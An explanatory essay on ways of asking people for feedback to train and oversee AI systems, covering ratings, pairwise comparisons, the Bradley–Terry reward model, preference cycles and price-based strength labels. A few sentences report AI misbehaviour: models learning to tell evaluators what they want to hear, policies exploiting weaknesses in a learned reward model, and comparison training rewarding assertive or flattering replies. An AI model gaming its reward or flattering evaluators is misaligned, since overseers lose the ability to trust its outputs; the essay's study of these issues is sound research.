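# Ways of asking people for feedback to train and oversee AI systems

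## What can people be asked about an AI system's behaviour?

Developers train many AI systems partly on human judgement. Someone answers a question about what the system has produced, and the developer uses the answer to change the system or decide whether it is fit for use. This is most useful when nobody can define good behaviour in advance. A programmer can score a chess program by its wins, but no formula separates a clear explanation from a muddled one. What the developer learns depends a good deal on the question. Asking someone whether an explanation is good provides less information than asking them to rewrite it, but also requires them to know less.

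A user asks a question-answering system, "Why is the sea salty?" The system replies that rivers carry dissolved minerals from rock into the sea, where water evaporates and the salt stays behind. The *policy* is the system in training, seen as a rule that turns questions into replies. An *overseer* is a person whose judgements train the system or check its work. A *query* is a question that the developer puts to the overseer, together with the set of answers the overseer may give.

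The definition should include the set of possible answers because it affects what each answer means. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two common additions to the choice between two outputs. One lets the overseer call the outputs equal, which developers usually record as a fifty-fifty preference. The other lets the overseer call them incomparable, in which case developers drop the pair from the data. Without these options, an overseer with no preference would have to pick an output anyway, and the data would record a preference they didn't have.

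Training can require far more scores than an overseer has time to give. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a system that needed a human reward for every action would have to wait for each one, and that people find it hard to keep numerical rewards consistent. So developers usually fit a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how people would judge an output, and use its scores in place of human ones during training. Training a policy to score well on such a reward model is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

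The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes the procedure for a language model in three steps. Developers first train the model to imitate a set of example answers. They then collect several replies to the same prompt, have a person rank them from best to worst, and train the reward model to predict such rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the judgements, without a reward model.

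### Labels and feedback

In *Efficient feedback*, an essay on Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses why developers do not stop after the imitation step, using a question-answering system as his example. He starts with image classification, where one set of labelled photographs can train many programs because the correct label for a photograph, such as "cat", is the same whichever program is learning from it.

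Example answers written by people work less well as labels. In the simplest version, the system gets no reward for a reply that differs from the human answer, so a correct explanation in other words scores the same as nonsense. Designers can reward similar replies instead, but someone then has to define similarity and tune the definition for each subject. The system also learns to answer as people do, so it does not learn to use stiff, formulaic prose where that is its clearest way of explaining, to outperform the human writers on subjects that are easy for it, or to admit that it lacks some piece of common sense. In longer conversations, users react to the system's mistakes, often with clarifying questions that people rarely need to ask each other, so the written examples cover the wrong situations.

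Feedback avoids these problems because the overseer scores the system's own replies. But each score is for a reply from one particular system. As training changes the policy, somebody has to judge the new replies it produces. A developer starting on a new system cannot reuse the old scores as freely as they could reuse the photographs.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people compare short video clips of systems that played Atari games or controlled simulated robots. Collecting these judgements throughout training improved performance and kept the systems from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward function. This is probably because a policy trained against a frozen reward model moves towards outputs that nobody has judged, where the reward model's predictions are least reliable.

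The contrast with labels is one of degree, though, because a reward model uses old judgements to predict how people would judge new replies. The Arbital essay proposes a similar evaluator to save human effort, trained alongside the question-answering system. Christiano was unsure whether the evaluator should predict scores or comparisons. He noted that scores would need constant adjustment as the system improved and the standard rose.

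### Kinds of query

Researchers have tried at least ten kinds of query. Applied to the question about the sea, they look like this:

| Query | Example question | Answers allowed | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Is this a question about science, cooking or travel?" | One category from a fixed list | Which category is right |
| Rating | "How good is this reply, from 1 to 10?" | A number on the scale | What standard each number stands for |
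| Comparison | "Which of these two replies is better?" | One of the two; sometimes "equal" or "incomparable" | Enough to tell the two apart |
| Ranking | "Put these four replies in order, best first." | Any of 24 orders | How each reply stands to the others |
| Strength judgement | "How much better is reply A than reply B?" | A point on a scale from "B far better" to "A far better" | The size of the difference as well as its direction |
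| Derivative query | "Would a slightly longer reply be better or worse?" | Better, worse or no change; sometimes a rate | How quality changes close to the present reply |
| Line query | "Move the slider from brief to detailed and stop at the best version." | Any point on the line | How to recognise the best version on that line |
| Correction | "Edit this reply to improve it." | Any edited version | One way to make the reply better |
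| Demonstration | "How would you answer this question yourself?" | Any reply | How to do the task |
| Written criticism | "What is wrong with this reply?" | Any comment | What the fault is, and how to describe it |

People can supply labels and demonstrations before the system exists. The other queries ask about something it has produced or could produce.

They also differ in how much skill they require. Many people can tell that an explanation is confusing without being able to write a better one, so Kaufmann and colleagues count passive judgement as the least demanding role for a person. But ratings are harder to give than they look. In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano wrote that he often had no absolute sense of how good an option was, because his opinion depended on the alternatives and on what the system could do.

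People often give something close to an answer to a derivative query in everyday speech. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (2024) gives the example of a customer who complains that the coffee is too hot. From this, the maker learns which way to change the temperature, but not by how much. Line queries come from design software. In the version that *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) describes, the user drags one slider, watches a preview change, and stops at the best position.

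New kinds of query can still be added to the list. For example, *Comparing Comparisons*, a 2024 workshop paper, introduced one in which people look at two pairs of outputs, say which pair is easier to compare, and then compare the outputs in that pair.

### Two ways of dividing the field

Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, sort queries into four groups and illustrate them with a warehouse robot that restocks shelves. In *showing*, a person demonstrates where an object should go. In *categorizing*, the person picks from a predefined set of labels, for instance by giving a single rating for how well the robot placed the object. *Sorting* means ranking options by preference, such as two ways of gripping a box. *Evaluating* means responding to parts of the behaviour, for example by adjusting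 the robot's grip midway or marking which stretch of a movement was good. A thumbs-up for a whole reply counts as categorizing, although most people would call it an evaluation.

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) derives the four groups from four features of a query: how much material it shows the person, how much the person gives in response, whether the person may intervene at chosen points, and how many answers are possible. The number of possible answers varies widely. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows two, and a ranking of N options allows N! (24 for four replies, 120 for five). If a task has T steps and A possible actions at each, a person can give A^T different demonstrations, which is more than a million for four actions and ten steps.

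Koppol and colleagues expected queries with more possible answers to be harder for people, and tested this on 144 online workers. Half answered queries about a game in which a player lands a spacecraft, and half about one-word captions for images. In both tasks, people rated evaluating as the most effortful and most frustrating, and took longest over it. Showing was among the easiest, even though it had by far the most possible answers. The researchers suspect that people don't consider every possible answer. Someone captioning a photograph, for example, doesn't go through every word they know.

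The study used deliberately simple versions of each query, so it provides little evidence of how hard it is to write a good explanation or a working program. Its measures of effort also gave conflicting results. Participants had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and in the caption task they reacted fastest during the evaluating query, which they called the most demanding.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, drew a finer grid after a survey of 141 papers. They describe each piece of feedback along nine dimensions:

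- Intent: whether the person means to evaluate, instruct, describe, or convey nothing at all.
- Expression: whether the person gives the feedback deliberately or lets it slip, as with a grimace.
- Engagement: whether the person volunteers it or responds to a request.
- Target relation: whether it concerns one output alone or sets several against each other.
- Content level: whether it concerns a whole output, a feature of outputs, or the circumstances of the judgement, such as the person's poor eyesight.
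- Target actuality: whether the person has seen the behaviour or imagines it.
- Temporal granularity: how long a stretch of behaviour it covers.
- Choice set size: how many answers the person could have given.
- Exclusivity: whether it is the only source of information about the goal.

On this grid, the familiar choice between two chatbot replies is evaluative, explicit, requested and relative. The person judges whole outputs that they have seen and has two possible answers.

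The extra dimensions distinguish between kinds of feedback that share a query name. A user who clicks thumbs-down unprompted and a paid worker who clicks it on request give the same rating, but a developer who pooled the two would misread both. As Metz and colleagues point out, optional clicks tend to come from people with strong feelings, and silence may count as mild approval.

Neither scheme fits every row of the table neatly. The nine-dimension scheme formally defines relative feedback as only "greater", "less" or "equal", which excludes strength judgements, where the person compares two outputs and also gives a number. The four groups have no obvious place for a derivative query, where the person compares a reply with a slight variation that may not exist yet. Both schemes describe what the person does better than they describe what can be learned from the answer. To learn from the answer,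 researchers need a mathematical model of how answers depend on values. For comparisons, they usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in scores into the probability of a preference. More general models treat any answer as a choice among options.

### Three assumptions about the answers

Training on people's answers makes sense only if the answers are truthful, precise and cheap enough to collect, whatever the query. Each of these conditions can hold in one setting and fail in another. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) lists influences on the quality of feedback that include the type of query, the task, the stage of training, and the person's knowledge and effort. Anyone testing one of these conditions therefore has to specify the query, the people and the system.

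An answer is *truthful* if it reports the overseer's judgement and that judgement is right. The two conditions can fail separately. A worker who is paid per answer and clicks at random reports no judgement, while a conscientious worker may honestly report a wrong one, such as a preference for a long, expert-sounding reply about the sea that is false. A researcher can test the reporting by varying what people gain from their answers and checking whether the answers change. Testing the judgement requires outputs whose quality is already known, and Metz and colleagues concede that bias is difficult to measure where human feedback is the only source of reward. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* says that RLHF "assumes that humans can accurately evaluate the tasks our AI systems are doing", and that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

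An answer is *precise* if it is both fine-grained and repeatable. The number of available answers limits how fine-grained it can be, and a researcher can measure repeatability by asking the same person the same question again. Metz and colleagues expect people to be more consistent when they have fewer options, so a finer scale may make answers less repeatable. Suppose an overseer gives a reply 62 points out of 100 on Monday and gives the same reply 78 on Thursday. If swings of that size are typical, a ten-point gap between two replies means very little, and a five-point scale might have worked as well. Repeatable answers can also be wrong, as when an overseer always prefers the longer reply, even if the shorter one is better.

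Answers are *cheap* if the developer can buy enough of them for the system being trained. If training needs n answers, each takes t hours, and an overseer earns w an hour, the cost is roughly n × t × w. The developer may have to pay part of this again whenever the policy changes so much that the old answers no longer cover its behaviour. A reward model lowers n. The choice of query affects both n and t, because a question that yields more information per answer may also take longer to answer. The wage depends on the subject. Almost anyone with an encyclopedia can check a reply about salt water, but checking computer code takes a programmer, and a developer who hires less expert people to save money risks getting false answers.

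## Why ask which of two outputs is better rather than ask for a score?

Developers commonly train language models on relative judgements and keep any ratings as supplementary data, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They do this even though scores seem more useful. If an overseer scores one explanation of why the sea is salty at 7 out of 10 and another at 4, the developer learns which is better and by how much, while a comparison gives only the order. Paul Christiano set out much of the case for comparisons in *Optimizing with comparisons*, on Arbital.

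### Moving standards and noisy scores

Christiano's first reason was that raters have no fixed standard for a score. In the first week of training, an overseer might give an 8 to a single true sentence about rivers and salt. Two months later, when the system writes clear paragraphs, the same sentence might get a 4. A reward model trained on both scores has conflicting data for the same reply. An overseer who compares two replies judges both by the standard they hold that day.

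Scores also bunch at the ends of a scale. Early in training almost every reply is bad, and if an overseer gives them all a 1, the system can't learn from the scores which are less bad. Christiano expected comparisons to help most at this stage. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same thing can happen at the top of the scale. If all the best items get the maximum score, their scores can't be used to rank them.

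Christiano thought raters would find it very difficult to spread their scores across the whole scale, because they would have to notice slight differences and be extremely consistent from one judgement to the next. If they missed slight differences, the system would have no incentive to make small improvements.

His other reason was that ratings are noisy. Suppose two replies have true scores of 100 and 101, and each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10. If an overseer rates each reply once, the difference between the ratings has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. Averaging over n pairs of ratings gives a standard error of 14.1/√n. This falls to half the true difference of 1 when n reaches about 800, so the developer needs about 1,600 ratings to establish which reply is better.

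Christiano hoped that direct comparisons would avoid most of this noise. An overseer may be unsure how much chemistry readers want, but that doubt affects both replies, so it may matter little to the choice between them. If the overseer could judge the difference directly with an error of 1 instead of 14.1, four judgements would be enough.

This assumes that the error shrinks with the difference between the replies. If it doesn't, comparisons can be worse than ratings. Suppose the overseer forms a separate impression of each reply, with the same error as before, and reports only which impression is higher. The overseer then picks the better reply about 53% of the time, and the developer needs roughly 1,250 comparisons to be as sure as with 800 pairs of ratings, because a comparison doesn't record the size of the difference.

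*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a little evidence on this from people. Ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply again in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called it "much better", but in only 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". If error shrank in proportion to the difference between replies, people would repeat slight preferences as reliably as strong ones. But there were only 75 repeated judgements, so the gap could be due to chance.

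### Turning comparisons into scores

Standard reinforcement learning needs a number for each output, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies one from comparisons. If r is a reply's hidden score, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores so that the formula predicts the answers people gave. The *loss*, which they try to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's answer.

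| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that the person prefers A | Loss if the person prefers A | Loss if the person prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Training penalizes a confident wrong prediction much more than an uncertain one. Each answer for A widens the gap between their scores and each answer for B narrows it, with a stronger effect the more the answer contradicts the prediction. If 73% of people prefer A, these effects balance at a gap of 1. The gap therefore depends on how often people choose A, so a tiny improvement that everyone notices can produce a very large gap.

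The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a single score has no meaning by itself. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model whose scores on one benchmark ran from −33.5 to about 2.7. Scores from their models trained on ratings mostly stayed within the raters' scale of 0 to 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. A developer can use those models to discard every reply that scores below 3. Comparisons alone provide no such threshold, because the better of two replies may still be unacceptable.

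The formula also determines how disagreements between people affect the ranking of replies, in a way that developers may not intend. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the model ranks each reply by its *Borda score*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

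Suppose three of five overseers rank the replies A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Three of the five prefer A to each of the other replies, so A's average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of the time against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. The reward model scores B highest, although a majority prefers A to B. Without C, A would have scored highest.

Whether this is a fault depends on the aim. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda scoring favours broadly acceptable replies over divisive ones, and that critics think it rewards blandness. The dependence on C is harder to defend, because language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, and the number of copies in the sample can change the scores of other replies.

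### Preferences that run in a circle

Any set of scores puts replies in a single order, but people's judgements may not fit one. An overseer might prefer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is more complete, and C to A because it is shorter. A group's preferences can also form a cycle, even when each member's preferences are consistent. If three overseers rank the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine preferences, call this a *Condorcet cycle*. A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of these comparisons gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

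Christiano's solution was to treat the comparison as the payoff of a zero-sum game. Two players each submit a reply. The player whose reply the overseer prefers gets 1 and the other gets −1, or both get 0 if the replies are the same. One system can play both sides.

In the circle, C beats A, B beats C and A beats B, so a player who always submits the same option can be beaten. As in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to submit each option one third of the time. Against an opponent who submits A, this mixture wins with C, loses with B and draws with A, for an average of zero. The same holds against B and C.

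At equilibrium, no alternative beats the mixture on average. Also, if you propose replacing any reply in the mixture, the replacement does worse than the original against at least one other reply. For example, C beats A, but C loses to B while A beats B. Christiano thought that this was basically enough for him to be happy with a system's behaviour. If one reply beats all the others, the equilibrium is to submit that reply every time, so the game has the same winner as an ordinary ranking.

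The guarantee does not ensure that any of the replies are good. If a system can produce only misleading replies, the equilibrium is a mixture of misleading replies, and if overseers reliably prefer a false reply, that reply wins the game. Three users who ask the same question may also get three different answers. Christiano claimed only that common training methods reach the equilibrium "if they converge". A system that keeps switching to whatever beats its present reply would not converge, because it would go from A to C to B and back to A.

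Researchers have since applied the idea to language models under the name *Nash learning from human feedback*. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how well it serves users who disagree. They assumed that each user gets between 0 and 1 unit of value from a reply and answers comparisons according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. The model's *rationality coefficient*, β, measures how reliably the answers follow the user's values. They measured the method's *distortion*, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves.

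The game's distortion is about β/2. For standard RLHF, distortion is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when developers also keep the policy close to the original model, as they usually do. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can do better than about β/2, so when β is 5, even the best method may achieve only about 40% of the possible average value. More reliable answers make the problem worse, because occasional inconsistency reveals that a preference is weak.

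It is unclear how often circles occur in practice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives a lower bound on the probability of a Condorcet cycle, and this bound approaches 1 as the number of replies grows. The result is of little use for estimating how often circles occur among the two to four replies that an overseer usually sees.

Preferences form a circle when a judge prefers reply A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most measurements of this come from *LLM judges*, language models that developers prompt to assess replies in place of people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports circles in 4.7% of its tests of GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random error could account for rates like these, since a judge choosing at random between each pair of three equally good replies would produce a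 circle a quarter of the time. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that people's preferences can be circular too, but notes that there is no curated dataset of such cases.

### The 2017 experiment

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested comparisons on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The systems never received the true reward, such as the game score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared pairs of clips that were each one to two seconds long. They typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair.

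The researchers trained the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, adding up its predicted rewards over each clip. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95% and stops a single mistake from producing a very large loss.

With 700 human answers per task, the robotics systems nearly matched systems trained on the true reward. On one task, a four-legged robot did better with human feedback, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips where it stood upright. Results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 answers per game. On most games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated answers based on the true score, or slightly worse. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because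 short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the comparable system trained on the true score because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 of their own answers, which took them under an hour to give. These results were promising, but they came from few trials, and each result with human feedback on the standard tasks came from a single training run.

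The experiment provides less support for comparisons over scores than its importance in the history of RLHF might suggest. The researchers chose comparisons because they found that people gave them more consistently than scores, but they did not test this by having people do both. In their direct test, a computer calculated the true total reward for each clip, and they trained the reward model to predict either those totals or comparisons based on them. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because rewards there varied widely in size and were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. Since the computer's scores had no human error, the test shows which signal was easier to learn from, but it doesn't show which question people answer better.

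### Direct tests on language models

Wang and colleagues came closer to a fair test with people. Annotators saw two replies to the same prompt, rated each for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and by how much. The researchers trained some reward models on the ratings and others on the comparisons, then tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks where the model must pick the better of two replies.

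| Training data | Overall accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by stated strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

Ratings did at least as well as comparisons on a benchmark made up entirely of comparisons. Plain comparisons came last, and adding the strength of each preference closed most of the gap. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format mattered less than whether training used all the information in the answers.

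They also found that annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. They took this as a sign that comparisons pick up differences too fine for a five-point scale. Some of this consistency may come from how the researchers collected and filtered the data. Annotators could not call two valid replies equal, and the researchers kept only the three most similar answers out of as many as five. Even if five annotators had chosen at random between "slightly better" for one reply and "slightly better" for the other, at least three would have agreed.

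Reward models can be trained on comparisons without the Bradley–Terry formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that reward models built as ordinary classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry ones, though it measured quality with another reward model rather than with people.

Other recent tests show that the form of the question can change an LLM judge's answers, though people may make different mistakes. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took the losing reply from each pair and rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. On average, this reversed the preferences of four LLM judges in about 35% of comparisons. When the judges scored the replies separately, the order reversed in only 9% of cases.

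A judge that noticed very little would also reverse few of its verdicts, so Tripathi and colleagues tested accuracy too. They took replies that broke one or more formatting instructions, made them sound more assertive, and paired them with replies that followed every instruction. Separate scores still identified the better reply about as often as before, but comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse reply had broken only one or two instructions. Training on comparisons can therefore reward a policy for sounding confident.

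Asking for a comparison can also make judges report differences where there are none. When Tripathi and colleagues showed the judges two replies of equal quality, the judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately. When comparing them directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, though the instructions allowed ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with two small OpenAI models. The models' average scores for the two sets of replies differed by less than 0.4 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The models still picked winners when asked to compare replies, and often picked a different one when asked again.

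In *MENLO* (2025), judges used a detailed rubric to assess how native-like replies sounded in 47 languages, either one at a time or in pairs. Seeing replies in pairs raised their accuracy in choosing the better one by up to 18 percentage points and also made their individual scores more accurate.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because MENLO still asked for scores but showed the judge two replies together. The second reply can provide the reference point that Christiano found lacking when he imagined rating one option alone, and scoring each reply still lets the judge record that both are equally good or equally bad. Wang and colleagues' annotators also saw both replies when rating them, so their result supports side-by-side ratings and may not apply to ratings of single replies.

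A developer can also combine ratings and comparisons. A hundred replies form 4,950 pairs, and many of those pairs compare two bad replies. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, suggest using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find the promising candidates and then comparisons to separate the closest ones. Fageot and colleagues found that combining the two worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items. Both teams tested their methods on simulated evaluators, whose answers followed formulas the researchers had chosen, so we don't yet know how much the combination helps with real people.

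## Can people say how much better one output is?

A plain comparison is *ordinal* feedback, which gives only an order. *Cardinal* feedback also gives the size of the difference. The order is enough to pick the better of two replies to one question, but the size matters when training improves some replies at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum observed this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) when they trained a language model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no reward model. The average loss on 100 examples kept out of the training data fell, but for 27% of the prompts the loss ended up higher than at the start.

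### What comparisons leave out

Whitfill and Slocum prove that a training method given only comparisons between replies to the same prompt can't always find the model a developer would prefer. The proof uses two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives the better reply to a question about drug doses, and Model 2 writes the better birthday poem. Two developers, Ana and Ben, agree on both comparisons, but Ana runs a clinic and prefers Model 1 overall, while Ben sells greeting cards and prefers Model 2.

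Ana and Ben would answer every comparison the same way, so their datasets would be identical. A training method that uses only the dataset therefore produces the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because they would agree on those too.

The paper also gives an example in which Model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has slightly better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is better overall by 99.6 units.

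The theorem implies that comparisons will sometimes pick the wrong model, but not how often. If most improvements are about equally important, counting wins works well enough. The theorem also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Ana and Ben would give different answers if asked which of the two improvements matters more, or which model they would rather have. But whole models are hard to judge. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two leading chatbots.

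### Can choice frequencies supply the strength?

The proof assumes that people answer comparisons with perfect consistency, but real people sometimes answer the same comparison differently. The Bradley–Terry model uses how often they choose each reply to estimate how strongly they prefer it. Ordinary comparisons may therefore seem to contain the missing information already.

Whitfill and Slocum object that choice frequencies can reflect how obvious an improvement is rather than how important it is. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without a glaring typo to the same reply with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both choice rates are close to 100%, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large. They also object that most datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, which isn't enough to calculate a frequency.

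I think the lack of repeated judgements is less serious than it sounds, because a reward model can pool similar pairs.

If people choose the shorter explanation in 60% of several thousand pairs, the reward model can learn a mild preference for brevity, even if each pair was judged only once. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) still consider it hard to learn the strength of preferences reliably this way. Pooling also doesn't solve the problem with the typo, because people are nearly unanimous about typos in general.

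### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to get the better of two replies instead of the worse one, a question borrowed from economics. The labellers were a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, hired at about $15 an hour. For each pair, they put the reply they preferred on top and typed in the most they would be happy to pay for it. They covered more than 25,000 pairs, taken from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The labellers reported that naming a price made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer.

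The prices seem to reflect real differences in quality. In one pair with a high price (6.34), the worse reply to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair with a low price (0.13), both replies explained the term "nuclear family", and the preferred one was more formal and informative.

To train on a price w, the researchers adjust the scores r to reduce the squared error:

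(r(better reply) − r(worse reply) − w)²

If a labeller would pay 5, the loss is 9 whether the scores differ by 2 or by 8, and training moves the difference toward 5. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this approach finds the preferred model if there are enough prices to cover every prompt and reply, and if value is proportional to money.

They then trained one model on prices and another on comparisons alone, and checked how well each model's implied score gaps matched prices that neither had seen. The error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on prices. Random numbers would not have helped, so the prices contain a learnable signal. The result doesn't show that this signal is importance, because a model trained to predict prices should be better at predicting them.

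Whitfill and Slocum also argue that Bradley–Terry must be wrong because the prices don't follow the bell-shaped logistic curve it assumes. This is weak evidence, because the curve describes how judgements of a single pair vary, and the model assumes nothing about how the gaps vary from one pair to another.

### Did the prices produce better models?

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge each model as a whole. The labellers compared the replies, put a price on each difference, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the model they preferred, or one they liked equally, in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on comparisons alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods favoured different models, training on prices did so 91.7% of the time and training on comparisons did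 so 33.3% of the time.

Using comparisons led to the wrong model being picked in about one case in six, and using prices prevented many of these errors. However, the researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which may have exaggerated the difference.

In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the human labellers. One language model learned from the exact differences between the reward model's scores, and the other learned only which score was higher. The first reached a 50% higher average score, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. These labels had no human error, so the result is closer to an upper limit on how much strength labels could help.

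The third experiment trained a chatbot on the labellers' real answers:

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred reply higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
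| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on prices lowered accuracy on style and raised it on substance, as intended. But both models scored close to chance on the unweighted measure, and the researchers gave no error estimates for these figures. The price-trained model's advantage on the price-weighted measure ranged from about 4 to 28 percentage points, depending on how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. The two models scored within half a point of each other on tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU.

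### Money as a yardstick

The labellers only stated what they would pay and never paid it. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from experimental economics that stated and real payments are broadly similar, but that evidence concerns other goods, and someone pricing a stranger's medical advice isn't buying anything for themselves. The five labellers are also too few to represent a chatbot's users. On a small set that several of them labelled, agreement was only about 67%.

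Prices also vary with wealth and habit. The researchers correct for this by dividing each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, so a person who always names large sums doesn't count for more. But this also shrinks the prices of someone who happened to get more serious cases. The method also assumes that the value of money is proportional to the amount, so that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1. This is doubtful for large sums.

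Paul Christiano had earlier proposed avoiding this last problem by choosing a fixed yardstick, such as an extra dollar in the user's bank account, and asking what *chance* of getting the better action instead of the worse one is worth that dollar. The strength of the preference is the inverse of that chance. If a 20% chance is worth a dollar, the improvement counts as 5, and if a 1% chance is worth a dollar, it counts as 100. The payment is always one dollar, so it doesn't matter whether larger sums have diminishing value. But for an improvement worth 100,000, the overseer would have to distinguish a 0.001% chance from a 0.002% chance, and few people have an intuition for probabilities that small.

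A deeper problem arises when the system is unsure what the overseer values, including how much they value the yardstick. Suppose the system assigns a 99% chance to the overseer valuing money normally, and a 1% chance to them valuing a dollar only a thousandth as much. In the likely case, action A is better than action B by $10. In the unlikely case, B is better by an amount that would normally be worth $2, but it is measured as $2,000 because each dollar matters so little to the overseer. Weighted by probability, A's advantage is $9.90 and B's is $20, so the system chooses B only because the overseer might value dollars so little.

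Christiano advised picking a yardstick whose value stays fairly stable, such as a basket containing a minute of the user's time and 0.1% of their daily income, and using it throughout a project. The choice of yardstick also affects how much weight a system gives each user. If the system measures everything in dollars, users with more money will tend to count for more.

Stakes can also vary from a cent to $10,000, and a few huge values can dominate training. Christiano suggested showing the system high-stakes cases more often and reducing their rewards in proportion. For example, a case that appears 100 times as often would count for a hundredth as much each time.

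### Sliders

An overseer can also express the strength of a preference without using a unit. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two videos of a robot serving a drink and had them move a slider towards the one they preferred. The middle meant no preference and either end meant a strong one. Unlike the slider in a line query, which people use to search for a new output, this one records an opinion about two fixed outputs.

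The researchers assumed that people push the slider to the end once the difference reaches some fraction of the largest possible difference. If the largest difference is 10 and the fraction is 70%, a difference of 3.5 puts the slider halfway, and a difference of 7 or more puts it at the end. The robot estimates this fraction for each person, along with their preferences. A halfway answer gives an estimate of the difference, while a plain comparison shows only that the difference is above zero. An answer at the end gives only a minimum, so a slider can't distinguish a serious error from a catastrophic one if both put it at the end.

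After 20 questions in simulated driving, using sliders instead of comparisons improved the match between learned and true preferences from 0.77 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The resulting behaviour improved less, from 97% of the best achievable reward to 100%, because comparisons were already enough to find nearly the best route.

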